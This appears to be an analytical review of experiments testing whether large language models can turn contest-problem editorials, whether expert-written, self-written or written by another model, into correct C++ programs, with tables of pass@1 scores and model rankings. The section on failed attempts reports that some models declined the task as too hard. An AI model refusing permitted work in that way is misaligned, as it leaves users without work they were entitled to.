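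The editorial describes this step only as "a merge sort like operation", after a standard method for combining sorted lists. To save time, it then stores each unbroken run of occupied icebergs as a starting point and a length, and adds that merging these runs "should still be similar". It doesn't explain what to do when two runs overlap and the extra penguins spill into a third. An experienced contestant can work this out quickly, but it's still part of designing the algorithm, so a model that gets it wrong has made a mistake in turning the editorial's idea into a complete algorithm rather than in coding it.

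The gold editorial for the seating problem from the first section never states that the students' order is fixed. DeepSeek-R1 misread this point when it wrote its own editorial. A model that codes the gold editorial's recurrence as written will respect the order anyway, but one that tries to improve the recurrence or fill in missing steps could repeat the mistake.

DeepSeek-R1's scores give more direct evidence against the assumption that gold editorials leave only coding to do. On the easiest third, it solved 17 of 26 problems with gold editorials and 23 with its own. It therefore solved at least six of the nine problems it had failed with gold editorials when it worked from its own. Each condition had a single run, so chance may explain some of the difference, but a model that can write a correct program for a problem has the coding ability the problem requires.

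The gold score is therefore not a strict upper limit on what a model can do with a correct plan, although Hadhoud and colleagues use it to estimate that limit. The plan's clarity also matters. Their expert found DeepSeek-R1's explanation of "Dependency Flood" easier to follow than the official one, although both describe the same solution.

Editorials can also give more than the idea. The pseudocode for "Dependency Flood" provides part of the implementation, and a recurrence like the one in the seating problem is already close to code. Some of the gain from 23.2% to 37.7% may therefore come from help with coding. Editorials don't cleanly separate finding the idea from coding it, so neither the gain nor the remaining failures measure a single ability.

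### Whether the models used the editorial

A model could also misunderstand a complete editorial or use a different method. For the 982 failed programs, Hadhoud and colleagues report the judge's verdicts but not whether each program used the editorial's algorithm. Their expert's detailed review covered 22 editorials by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, not programs based on gold editorials. So the claim that the remaining failures are coding failures is an inference from the experiment's design that nobody confirmed by reading the programs.

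The instruction to follow the editorial exactly was meant to keep models to the expert's plan, but it doesn't suit every editorial. The editorial for the seating problem offers two solutions, and a program cannot follow both. If an editorial leaves out a step, a model that follows the instruction literally may leave it out too. Hadhoud and colleagues didn't compare this wording with a looser one, such as an invitation to use the editorial as a guide.

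In at least two cases, a model failed with the editorial on a problem it had solved without one. Llama-3.3-70B, a downloadable model from Meta, solved one problem in the middle third unaided and none with gold editorials. GPT-4o failed with the editorial on the only problem it had solved in the hardest third. These are only two cases, though there may be more, because a gain on one problem offsets a loss on another in the total number solved. They still show that failing with the editorial doesn't prove a problem is beyond the model's coding ability.

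### Whether every failure was a real attempt

Some responses counted as compile errors contained no C++ program. Hadhoud and colleagues found 91 of these in 4,731 runs across all three conditions. In some, the model declined the task, for example by replying that the problem was too hard to solve in the requested format. In others, it wrote an explanation but stopped just before the code, or it wrote a full solution in another language such as Python.

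A refusal isn't evidence of how well a model codes, and a Python solution might have been correct. Another 12 programs compiled but crashed without printing anything. Hadhoud and colleagues regard these as similar to the missing programs, since the judge had no answer to check.

The 91 failures without a program are too few to change the overall result. Even if all of them had occurred with gold editorials, they would make up only 9% of the failures in that condition. But they were heavily concentrated in o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which together failed 256 times across the three conditions. If two thirds of the 91 came from these two models, about a quarter of their failures contained no program. Their scores with gold editorials partly measure whether they submit a program at all.

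Some models, including the small Qwen3-8B, occasionally reached their token limit while still reasoning, before writing any code. With a higher limit, the same models might have solved some of these problems.

The programming language also affects the score. Hadhoud and colleagues repeated the test in Python with some of the models, and nearly all of them did worse, with or without editorials. Python runs more slowly than C++, so a faithful Python version of the right algorithm can still exceed the time limit. A model given the same editorial can therefore appear worse at coding because the evaluator requires Python instead of C++.

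Later work suggests that some of the failures also come from how the model is prompted. In a 2026 master's thesis, Hadhoud split the task of turning an editorial into code among several agents, which are copies of a model with separate roles. They planned the program, criticised the plan, wrote the code and debugged it. An automated search also improved their prompts. Pass@1 for a model with 20 billion parameters rose from 47.0% to 59.0%.

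The starting score matches that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with gold editorials in the original experiment, so the thesis probably started from that condition. If so, the number of problems solved rose from 39 to 49, and a better procedure let the model solve at least 10 of the 44 problems it had failed before.

Those 10 failures each came from a single attempt with a simple prompt. They can still be called coding failures, since the model did write faulty programs the first time, but they are weaker evidence about its ability than the phrase "implementation limitations" suggests. The 62.3% average failure rate with gold editorials is best read as an upper limit on how often these models failed because of coding alone under these conditions.

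### A second experiment, on AtCoder problems

Zhang, Ma and colleagues had already tested gold editorials in *Coding Triangle* (July 2025). They used problems A to F from the AtCoder Beginner Contest, a regular online contest in which problem A is the simplest and later problems are generally harder. They describe the test set as 200 problems, but also as problems A to F of contests 175 to 374, which would make 1,200.

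Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, two versions of Qwen2.5 and the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Each model wrote C++ programs from the problem statement alone, from an editorial it had written itself, and from AtCoder's editorial. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests that AtCoder has made public. Zhang and colleagues found that these tests miss special cases for some problems, so a few faulty programs may have passed.

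As in the later experiment, gold editorials raised pass@1 considerably and still left many difficult problems unsolved. The effect depended on difficulty:

| Difficulty | Effect of the gold editorial on DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B |
|---|---|
| Easy problems | Little gain for either model |
| Harder problems | The two models reached similar scores |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that on easy problems the models struggled with details of reasoning and coding, which a correct analysis doesn't fix. The models may also have already solved most of the easy problems, which would leave an editorial little to add.

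The small gain on easy problems seems to conflict with the results of Hadhoud and colleagues, whose models gained most, on average, on the easiest third. Both experiments tested DeepSeek-V3, which in the later one solved 9 of the 26 easiest problems without the editorial and 16 with it. The two experiments probably differ in what counts as easy. The first problems in a beginners' contest require almost no special idea, whereas the easiest third of a regional university contest can require a good one. DeepSeek-V3 failed about two thirds of those university problems without help, which left many that the editorial could help it solve.

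The result on harder problems supports a different argument about ability, that if two models score differently unaided but similarly with the same editorial, they differ mainly in their ability to find the idea. This argument doesn't require the editorial to be complete, because any gap affects both models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unaided scores on the harder problems depended mainly on reasoning and understanding rather than code generation.

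That conclusion may not extend beyond these two models. On the 83 university and regional problems, GPT-5 solved 83.1% with gold editorials and DeepSeek-V3 solved 28.9%. Both had the same editorials, so models can also differ greatly in how well they understand an editorial, fill in its gaps and turn it into code.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a gold editorial helps a model write test cases. The model had to produce inputs that exposed every incorrect program human contestants had submitted for a problem, which required knowing which special cases cause trouble. Gold editorials did not significantly improve its results. Giving it a correct program helped much more, especially on problems E and F.

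This supports the view that editorials leave out things a programmer needs to know. An editorial typically explains the main method and leaves the special cases to the reader. A correct program has to handle those cases, so a model can learn about them from reading one. If a model working from an editorial fails on a special case, the editorial may never have mentioned it. Whether this is a coding failure depends on whether recognising special cases counts as part of coding or of solving the problem.

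### No repeat on newer models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the gold-editorial experiment by Hadhoud and colleagues on models released in 2026. The strongest model in their experiment, GPT-5, was released in August 2025.

The closest recent work, *Pseudo2CodeQA* (Rahman, Koana and Danish, 2026), addresses a different question. Its 300 tasks are everyday jobs such as processing data or calculating payments, and even the hard ones need only about 25 to 45 lines of code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than an independent expert, wrote the pseudocode.

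The main result also comes from a system in which the model writes its own pseudocode before producing code and tests. This system received an overall quality score of 4.78, compared with 4.31 for the best model without it. Rahman and colleagues also built the system on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already among the 19 models in the earlier experiment. The result is weak evidence about whether the newest models still fail when an expert supplies the algorithm.

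A repeat on the same 83 problems might not answer that question either. GPT-5 already solved 56 of them unaided, and a stronger model would probably solve more. If it solved 75, the gold editorials could raise its total by at most eight, and few failures would be left to study. A repeat would be more informative if it used harder problems and had an expert read the failed programs to find out whether each model had understood the editorial before it made its mistake.

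## When the model writes its own editorial first

The hints in the earlier experiments gave the model outside information, such as an expert's explanation or an accepted program. When the model writes its own editorial before coding, the editorial contains only what the model can work out from the problem statement. It therefore isn't a hint, and any gain must come from how the model organises its effort. The model may think for longer, or it may do better when it chooses a method before writing code.

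Hadhoud and colleagues tested this on the same 83 problems with two separate requests. They first asked the model for a detailed editorial that restated the problem, explained the method step by step and argued that it was correct. The editorial could include brief pseudocode but no actual code. They then gave the model the problem statement and the finished editorial, which it could no longer change, and asked for a program.

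### Results for the 19 models

On average, writing their own editorial first made almost no difference to the models' results. The 19 models produced 364 accepted programs with their own editorials and 366 without. The table shows the average pass@1 and the scores for six of the models.

| Model | No editorial | Own editorial | Gold editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
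| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.7% | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| o3 | 51.8% | 45.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33.7% | 27.7% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |

With their own editorials, eight models solved more problems, ten solved fewer and one solved the same number. For ten of the 19, the change was two problems or fewer, which could easily be chance in a single run. DeepSeek-R1 raised the average by solving 14 more problems, while the other 18 models together solved 16 fewer.

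Writing their own editorials first helped models slightly on the easiest problems and hurt them on the hardest. Their average score rose from 41.3% to 43.1% on the easiest third and fell from 8.0% to 6.5% on the hardest. GPT-OSS-120B solved as many problems as before in the easiest third, but five fewer in the middle third and three fewer in the hardest. A model's plan for a hard problem is more likely to be wrong, so committing to it is riskier.

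The three largest drops all came from OpenAI models running at medium reasoning effort (o3 and the two GPT-OSS models). GPT-5 ran at high effort and gained one problem. Perhaps a model that reasons less commits to a plan too early, but three models from one company are weak evidence.

Programs also failed differently when models wrote their own editorials first. More of them compiled and ran, but many of these gave wrong answers. Writing the editorial seems to have helped some models produce code that ran, but not find the right method.

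Zhang and colleagues had found much the same on AtCoder problems. The models they tested, including the reasoning model QwQ-32B, did not score significantly higher when they wrote their own editorials first. Scores sometimes rose slightly, and sometimes fell because the editorial was flawed. Their explanation is that a model's analysis and its code come from the same understanding of the problem, so writing the analysis down first rarely corrects a mistake.

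### How a wrong plan carries over into the code

For example, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 both wrote faulty editorials for the seating problem, in which the students' order is fixed, and both resulting programs gave wrong answers.

DeepSeek-R1's editorial assumes that a shift lets students move freely. It places all the arts-computing pairs first, then the remaining arts students, then the empty seats. For the first sample, C.AAAC, this gives ACACA., with an arts student at the head of the table. But the first student in line is from computing and nobody can get past them, so even a careful implementation of this plan would fail.

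GPT-5 made a subtler mistake. Its editorial removes the empty seats, pairs unlike neighbours from left to right, then tries to pair up whoever is left. If four students sit in the order A, A, C, A, with two pairs of seats, this method pairs the second student with the third. This leaves an arts student alone at each end, so the method needs three pairs of seats when there are only two. Yet the original seating is valid, because the computing student shares a pair with the last arts student. The gold editorial's dynamic programming avoids the error by comparing both ways of pairing each student.

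A model that codes directly can abandon a method halfway through if it notices a problem. In the own-editorial condition, the prompt required the model to follow its editorial exactly, so if the editorial was wrong, the model had to disobey the prompt to write a correct program. Hadhoud and colleagues say that a flawed editorial can "lock the model into a flawed plan". The two examples fit this explanation, but they don't show that either model would have solved the problem without an editorial.

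In a small follow-up with four downloadable models, Hadhoud and colleagues let each model assess and rewrite its own editorial up to five times before coding. The effects were small and mostly positive. Letting the model see the judge's verdict and revise its program helped more, but this also gave the model outside information and extra attempts.

### What an expert found in 22 editorials

To see how often the plan was at fault, an expert read the editorials that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the 11 problems of the 2025 university contest. The expert, an IOI medallist who had competed at the ICPC World Finals, did not know which model wrote each editorial.

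| Expert's judgement of the editorial | Editorials | Programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 | 12 |
| Incorrect | 7 | 0 |

Nine of GPT-5's 11 editorials were correct, compared with six of DeepSeek-R1's 11. Of the two models' seven incorrect editorials, five described a method that doesn't solve the problem and two described a sound method that was too slow. Three programs failed despite correct editorials; two ran out of time and one crashed. So seven of the ten failures came from an incorrect editorial and three from the code.

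The models rarely misread the task. In 21 of the 22 editorials, the expert found no crucial detail of the problem wrong or missing. In the other, DeepSeek-R1 added a constraint that isn't in the problem.

Most of the faults were in the reasoning, and some were small. In "Dependency Flood", the problem about course prerequisites, GPT-5's editorial tracks the longest chain of courses before each course but ignores the chain after it. Suppose there are three semesters, course 1 comes before course 2, and course 3 comes before course 4. Making course 2 a prerequisite for course 3 creates a chain of four courses, which is too long. GPT-5's method counts only courses 1, 2 and 3, so it accepts the new prerequisite. The expert thought the editorial needed only minor edits, but the program still failed.

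That editorial also named the same general technique as the gold one. Choosing the right family of algorithms was a weak sign of success, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that an algorithm's name did not help GPT-3.5.

Assessing editorials this closely can take an expert several hours, so Hadhoud and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model outside the main experiment, to judge the editorials of all 19 models. They gave it the problem statement, the gold editorial and the model's editorial. Its verdict of correct or incorrect matched the expert's in 18 of the 22 cases the expert had assessed (81.8%).

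Two judges who label most editorials "correct" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance alone would give about 53.3% agreement here, so kappa is (0.818 − 0.533) / (1 − 0.533), or 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The published figures imply that the automated judge rejected three editorials that the expert accepted and accepted one that the expert rejected. The judge and the expert barely agreed beyond chance on how serious the errors were, with a kappa of 0.15.

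An agreement of 0.61 is good enough for comparing large groups of editorials but leaves individual labels doubtful. It also comes from one contest and two fairly strong models, while the judge also labeled the work of much weaker ones. Because there was only one expert, the 0.61 can't be compared with the agreement between two experts.

The judge's labels still correlated with whether programs were accepted for every model, from 0.39 for Llama-3.1-405B to 0.79 for GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi-K2. Wrong algorithms were the most common fault for most of the models. A few programs passed even though the judge had labeled their editorials wrong, so either the label was wrong or the model corrected the plan while coding.

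### DeepSeek-R1 and the gold editorial

Hadhoud and colleagues treat the gold score as an approximate upper bound, but DeepSeek-R1 solved 38 problems with its own editorials, compared with a gold score of 36. This overall lead could be chance, but the breakdown by difficulty is more informative.

| Problems solved by DeepSeek-R1 | Easiest third (26) | Middle third (28) | Hardest third (29) |
|---|---|---|---|
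| No editorial | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| Own editorial | 23 | 11 | 4 |
| Gold editorial | 17 | 15 | 4 |

Gold editorials helped DeepSeek-R1 more than its own editorials did on the middle third of problems by difficulty, where it probably lacked the idea more often. Its own editorials helped more on the easiest third, where it could usually find the idea and may have needed a fuller explanation than an expert writes.

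Another possible reason is that DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before every answer. When it wrote its own editorial, it worked through the problem twice, once for the editorial and once for the program, compared with once in the other two conditions. But other reasoning models also had two passes, and o3 and both GPT-OSS models did worse, so a second pass can't be enough by itself.

Whatever the cause, 43.4% understates what DeepSeek-R1 can do with a suitable plan. It solved at least 42 of the 83 problems (50.6%) with one editorial or the other, even assuming that the two sets of solved problems overlapped as much as possible within each third. That figure is slightly inflated because it counts the better of two attempts. Still, a gold score measures performance with one correct plan, in one wording, on one try, so it makes more sense as a lower estimate of the model's coding ability than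 as an upper bound.

### Editorials passed between models

Hadhoud and colleagues also had one model write the editorial and another write the program. Qwen3-Coder-480B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B wrote the programs. The editorials came from five stronger writers, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Such an editorial gives the coding model outside information, as a gold editorial does, but it may be wrong.

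Every coder did at least as well with another model's editorials as with its own, and often much better. With another model's editorials, the larger coders sometimes even beat the scores they got with gold ones. This is harder to reconcile with gold editorials being an upper bound than DeepSeek-R1's case is. Even for GPT-5, two of the 11 editorials that the expert read were wrong, whereas the gold ones are presumably all correct. A coder that does better with the less reliable set must gain enough from the correct editorials to make up for the wrong ones.

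"Hungry Piplups", the problem about penguins and icebergs, shows where such gains could come from. GPT-5's editorial avoids the gold editorial's poorly explained merging step by using the fact that the order of arrival doesn't affect which icebergs end up occupied. The program can therefore count how many penguins aim for each iceberg, then go along the row, tracking how many still need a place.

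Suppose penguins aim for icebergs 2, 3, 3 and 4. One settles on iceberg 2. Two arrive at 3, where one settles and one waits. Another arrives at 4, where one settles and the other moves on to 5. The program never has to merge anything. The expert classed this as the same approach as the gold editorial, and GPT-5's program passed.

A fuller editorial can also include decisions the coder would otherwise have to make. DeepSeek-R1's editorial for "Dependency Flood" specifies which arrays to store, how to initialize them and how to handle a prerequisite that already exists. A coder that scores higher with it has shown that it can write the program once those details are settled. The ceiling therefore depends on how detailed the plan is, and it would approach 100% if the plan were a finished program.

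Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which scored about as well with editorials written by QwQ-32B as with AtCoder's own.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had models write short numbered plans, without code or pseudocode, and gave the plans to other models. They used 175 LiveCodeBench problems from early 2025 and averaged the results over three plans per problem. The table gives pass@1 for five of the models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026.

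| Coder | No plan | Own plan | Plan by GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.7% | 66.9% | same as own plan |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1% | 56.6% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7% | 50.7% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.4% | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30.3% | 27.6% | 52.0% |

Both DeepSeek models did better with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans than GPT-5.6-Sol did with the same plans. Unless the DeepSeek models were correcting the plans as they went, some of GPT-5.6-Sol's failures must have been in coding. On a second benchmark of 217 everyday functions, however, GPT-5.6-Sol made the best use of its own plans. Wang and colleagues had no expert plans to compare with, so their results don't test the gold score directly.

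The quality of a plan matters as much as having one. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six coding models plans in a fixed template. Pass@1 scores were 7.5% higher with plans written by GPT-5-Mini than with plans written by a 7-billion-parameter model, and a model given poor plans could score lower than it did with no plan. Scores also often fell when a model was told only "Let's think step by step" and had to do its own planning.

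### Models that already reason before answering

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so they may have planned the solution before anyone asks for an editorial. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* that in code generation, the models mostly used these chains to choose how to write the program and check it.

In one example, Qwen3-32B generated 7,430 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before writing a 12-line function that finds the two closest numbers in a list. It used about 2,700 tokens to understand the task and choose a method, 1,500 to draft code and 2,900 to revise it. Planning and coding were mixed, so the model could still change its method after drafting code, which a fixed editorial would prevent.

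Huang and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B only the first half of the reasoning and had it write the program with reasoning switched off. They found no significant drop in correctness. The first half usually contained enough for a solution, much as an editorial would. However, the tasks were short functions and bug fixes, and a hard contest problem may need all of the reasoning.

A separate planning step might still help a model stay within its output limit. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) studies models that use up this limit on reasoning before writing any code. Requesting the plan and the program separately gives each its own limit, but a reasoning model starts reasoning again on the second request and can use up that limit too.

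The most direct 2026 evidence on models writing their own plans comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested 13 models this way on LiveCodeBench problems. Writing a plan first helped five models and hurt eight. The four Qwen3 models and GPT-5.6-Sol improved, while both DeepSeek models and all six Gemma and Ministral models got worse, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash losing 8.6 points.

Wang and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever they could, so their results are limited evidence about reasoning models. A model that can't reason privately should gain the most from a written plan, yet most of these models gained nothing. A large benefit for reasoning models therefore looks unlikely, but DeepSeek-R1's gain of 14 problems is hard to dismiss. None of these experiments gave a reasoning model the same total amount of thinking with and without a separate editorial, which is the comparison needed to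 show whether the editorial itself helps.

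## How assistance changes the ranking of models

Editorials help some models much more than others, so they change the models' ranking. In the experiment by Hadhoud and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 ranks seventh of 19 without an editorial, tied for second when given its own editorials, and ninth when given gold ones. The table gives the ranks of the nine leading models and the number of problems each solved out of 83.

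| Model | No editorial | Own editorial | Gold editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1st (56) | 1st (57) | 1st (69) |
| o3 | 2nd (43) | tied 2nd (38) | 3rd (53) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3rd (36) | tied 2nd (38) | 2nd (60) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4th (34) | 6th (26) | 4th (49) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5th (32) | 5th (31) | 5th (45) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6th (28) | 8th (23) | tied 7th (39) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7th (24) | tied 2nd (38) | 9th (36) |
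| Claude Opus 4 | 8th (18) | 7th (25) | tied 7th (39) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9th (14) | 9th (16) | 6th (40) |

The same nine models fill the top nine places in every condition, and GPT-5 is always first. Most of the changes in rank are between second and ninth place.

### Why the leaders change places

Without help, o3 solved seven more problems than Gemini 2.5 Pro (51.8% against 43.4%). Each solved 18 of the 26 easiest problems, so o3's lead came from harder ones. With gold editorials, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 24 problems and o3 only 10, which put Gemini 2.5 Pro seven ahead (72.3% against 63.9%). It led at all three levels of difficulty. Without help, Gemini 2.5 Pro had probably failed more often than o3 because it lacked an idea that the editorial supplied.

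Part of o3's shortfall may have little to do with its coding ability, because it was one of the two models that most often replied without a C++ program. If a quarter of its 30 failures with gold editorials were missing programs, that would be seven or eight problems, which is about Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead. o3 also ran at medium reasoning effort, and a higher setting might have changed its rank in any column.

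With gold editorials, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 26 more problems, the largest gain of any model, and rose from ninth to sixth. Claude Opus 4 solved 21 more. The automated judge found that an unusually large share of the editorials these two models had written described a correct method that was too slow. A gold editorial replaces such a method with a fast one, which may be why both models gained so much.

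DeepSeek-R1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for second place when using their own editorials, partly because o3 lost five problems. DeepSeek-R1 solved 23 of the easiest third of problems, as many as GPT-5, while o3 solved 20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19, but it was behind both on the other 57. A separate table in the paper puts DeepSeek-R1 slightly ahead, at 47.5%, but that figure equals 38 out of 80, so it probably leaves out three problems.

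### Gains in points and the share of failures removed

With the gold editorials, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 26 more problems than it had without them, and GPT-5 solved 13 more. GPT-5 could have gained at most 27, because it had already solved the other 56 of the 83 problems. To match Claude Sonnet 4's gain, it would have had to solve 82.

This is a ceiling effect: a model that starts near the maximum score has little room to improve, however useful the help is. One way to allow for it is to divide the gain by the number of problems the model had failed:

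share of failures removed = (aided − unaided) / (total − unaided)

For GPT-5 this is (69 − 56) / (83 − 56), or 48%. The table compares six of the models.

| Model | Problems gained | Problems failed without help | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 69 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 47 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21 | 65 | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 | 49 | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 27 | 48% |
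| o3 | 10 | 40 | 25% |

When given the editorial, Claude Sonnet 4 has the largest net gain in problems solved, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has the largest net gain as a share of the problems it failed without the editorial. Of the 19 models, GPT-5 ties for sixth on the first measure and ranks second on the other. Net gain is the number of problems a model solves only with the editorial minus the number it solves only without it.

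The two models' failures also differed in difficulty. Two thirds of GPT-5's were in the hardest third of problems, compared with 42% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Separating the levels makes the comparison fairer:

| Net failures removed | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 of 2 | 5 of 7 | 7 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 of 17 | 11 of 23 | 5 of 29 |

GPT-5 gained more than Claude Sonnet 4 on the hardest problems by either measure. Claude Sonnet 4's larger total gain comes from easier problems, most of which GPT-5 could already solve.

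Education researchers face the same choice when they measure how much a class has learned. Hake's *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* divides a class's improvement by the largest improvement possible and calls the result the normalized gain. A class that goes from 44% to 63% has gained 19 of a possible 56 points, or 0.34. *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement* (2007) explains that simple subtraction penalises students who start with high scores, because they have little left to learn.

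Dividing by the remaining room for improvement may tilt the comparison the other way. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) compared this measure, normalized gain, with Cohen's d, which divides the improvement by the spread of the scores. They studied men and women in 43 science courses, and the men started with the higher average in 41 of them. Men benefited more in 33 courses when measured by normalized gain, but in 22 when measured by Cohen's d. Nissen and colleagues conclude that normalized gain favours groups that start high. They chose to treat Cohen's d as the fairer measure, but their argument is still a reason not to read GPT-5's 48% as a neutral correction.

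Luck in the unaided test also affects the share of failures that editorials remove. *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum* (Zu, 2026) cites work showing that measurement error can make starting score and normalized gain appear related when they are not. Suppose GPT-5 would normally solve 59 problems unaided, three more than it did in this test. The editorials would then have removed 10 of 24 failures, or 42%. The same three-problem error would change Claude Sonnet 4's share by less, because it had many more failures.

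The number of extra problems solved is the practical benefit for someone deciding whether to supply editorials. The share of failures removed is more useful for measuring how often an editorial lets a model solve a problem it would otherwise fail. Reporting the scores with and without editorials lets readers calculate either measure.

### When help pushes every model towards the ceiling

Strong hints can hide differences between models as well as reveal them. In *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback*, Le, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 440 faulty programs to repair. A model that failed received up to ten rounds of hints, which became more detailed if it kept failing.

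With assistance, the share of programs DeepSeek V3.2 repaired rose from 65.7% to 99.3%, and the share Mistral Small 3.2 repaired rose from 13.4% to 79.8%. Mistral Small gained almost twice as many percentage points, but DeepSeek eliminated a larger share of its failures (98%, compared with 77% for Mistral Small).

The hints also narrowed the gap between the models. When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen3 Coder 30B revised their programs without hints, they repaired 78.6% and 57.7% of them, respectively. With hints, they repaired 95.5% and 90.9%, which reduced the gap from 21 percentage points to less than five.

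Le and colleagues also score each model from 0 to 6 on how much help it needed, giving higher scores for success with vaguer hints. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B differed by only two in how many of the 440 programs they completed, but GPT-4o-mini scored 3.80 and Llama scored 3.21. Help can also separate models that both fail without it. With a human tutor, GPT-4 solved problems that it and GPT-3.5 had both failed, but GPT-3.5 still could not.

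### Placing a model among human teams

Hadhoud and colleagues give each model a virtual rank percentile, which is its place among the human teams on a scale from 0 to 1. It depends only on the number of problems solved, and 0.5 is the median. A model that finished ahead of 12 of 16 teams would have a percentile of 12/16, or 0.75. They then average these percentiles over the seven contests.

A model's percentile depends on how closely the human teams are bunched. Solving one more problem may move a model past many teams in the middle of the scoreboard but none near the top. The average also gives a university contest with 15 teams the same weight as a regional with 80, though placing above the median may mean much more in one than in the other.

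An Elo rating, the kind used in chess, takes the strength of the opponents into account. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CODEELO*, gave models problems from recent Codeforces contests and found the rating r that fits each model's rank m:

m = sum over all human contestants of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − their rating)/400))

Each term is the chance that a contestant would finish ahead of the model. A contestant with the same rating adds 0.5, and one rated 400 points higher adds about 0.91. Codeforces hides each problem's algorithm tags from contestants, and Quan and colleagues also hid them from the models so that the tags couldn't serve as hints.

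Even unaided, models and people rarely compete under the same conditions. Hadhoud and colleagues ignored time penalties, which helps the models, but allowed them only one submission per problem, whereas teams in a contest can correct a rejected program. Other comparisons differ in other ways:

- *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) took the best of five submissions. Models with fairly low pass@1 reached medal scores at the IOI.
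- *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared single attempts by GPT-5.5 with contestants who had five hours and up to 50 submissions per task.
- *ALE-Bench* (2025) placed o4-mini-high in the top 11.8% of people by rating but only the top 22.3% by average performance, and warns that ratings probably overstate AI skill.

Ficek and colleagues' run on IOI 2026 is the closest match, and it also used the contestants' time limits, internet restrictions and submission platform.

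A gold editorial makes a much bigger difference than any of these rules, because it gives the model the methods that the human teams spent the contest looking for. A few models passed 0.8 with gold editorials, but that doesn't mean they had become better contestants than most of the teams. A fair comparison would give the teams the editorials too, and they would presumably solve far more problems.

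A low percentile with assistance is more informative than a high one. A model that is given the solution and still finishes below teams that had to find it has trouble reading a plan or turning it into code, although being limited to a single submission may explain part of the gap.

### When to use an aided ranking

An aided ranking measures how well models turn a given plan into a working program. It suits users who already have a plan, such as a team whose senior engineer designs the algorithms and leaves the coding to a model. The unaided ranking is a better guide for users who expect the model to find the method itself.

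Whether models receive help can greatly affect which one a user should choose. Unaided, GPT-OSS-20B solved 28 problems and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 14, so GPT-OSS-20B is clearly the better choice for a user who needs a model to find algorithms. With gold editorials, they solved 39 and 40 respectively, so the choice comes down to price and speed.

The ranking also depends on the kind of help. In *When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025), ten models received a one-sentence summary of each problem, then comments on up to five attempts from a simulated user who had the full problem and its solution. Some models moved four places compared with an ordinary test on LiveCodeBench problems, though the best models generally stayed near the top. Because the summary left out important details, a model's place partly reflected how well it recovered them from the comments. This ranking is therefore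 a better fit for users who work with a model in conversation than a gold-editorial ranking, which suits users who write a full specification first.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash overtook GPT-5.6-Sol once both used GPT-5.6-Sol's plans. If a model will be working from another model's plans, it therefore makes sense to test it with those plans.

### Leads too small to trust

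Many of the rankings in the first table depend on a few problems. Suppose two equally good models disagree on 17 problems, each equally likely to be solved by either one. Chance alone would put one model at least five problems ahead a third of the time, and at least seven ahead about one time in seven. A paired comparison, which counts the problems that only one of the two models solved, would show how likely chance is to produce the gap between a particular pair.

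By this standard, several differences between models given gold editorials mean very little. Claude Sonnet 4 is sixth by one problem and leads ninth-placed DeepSeek-R1 by only four. The one-problem gap between GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Opus 4 when each uses its own editorials means just as little, as does the two-problem gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B without help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's seven-problem lead over o3 is also uncertain. The 14-problem swing between the two conditions is better evidence that gold editorials helped Gemini 2.5 Pro more than o3. Claude Sonnet 4's 15-problem swing against GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1's 14-problem gain with its own editorials are similar. GPT-5's first place is the most certain result, with leads of 13, 19 and 9 problems.

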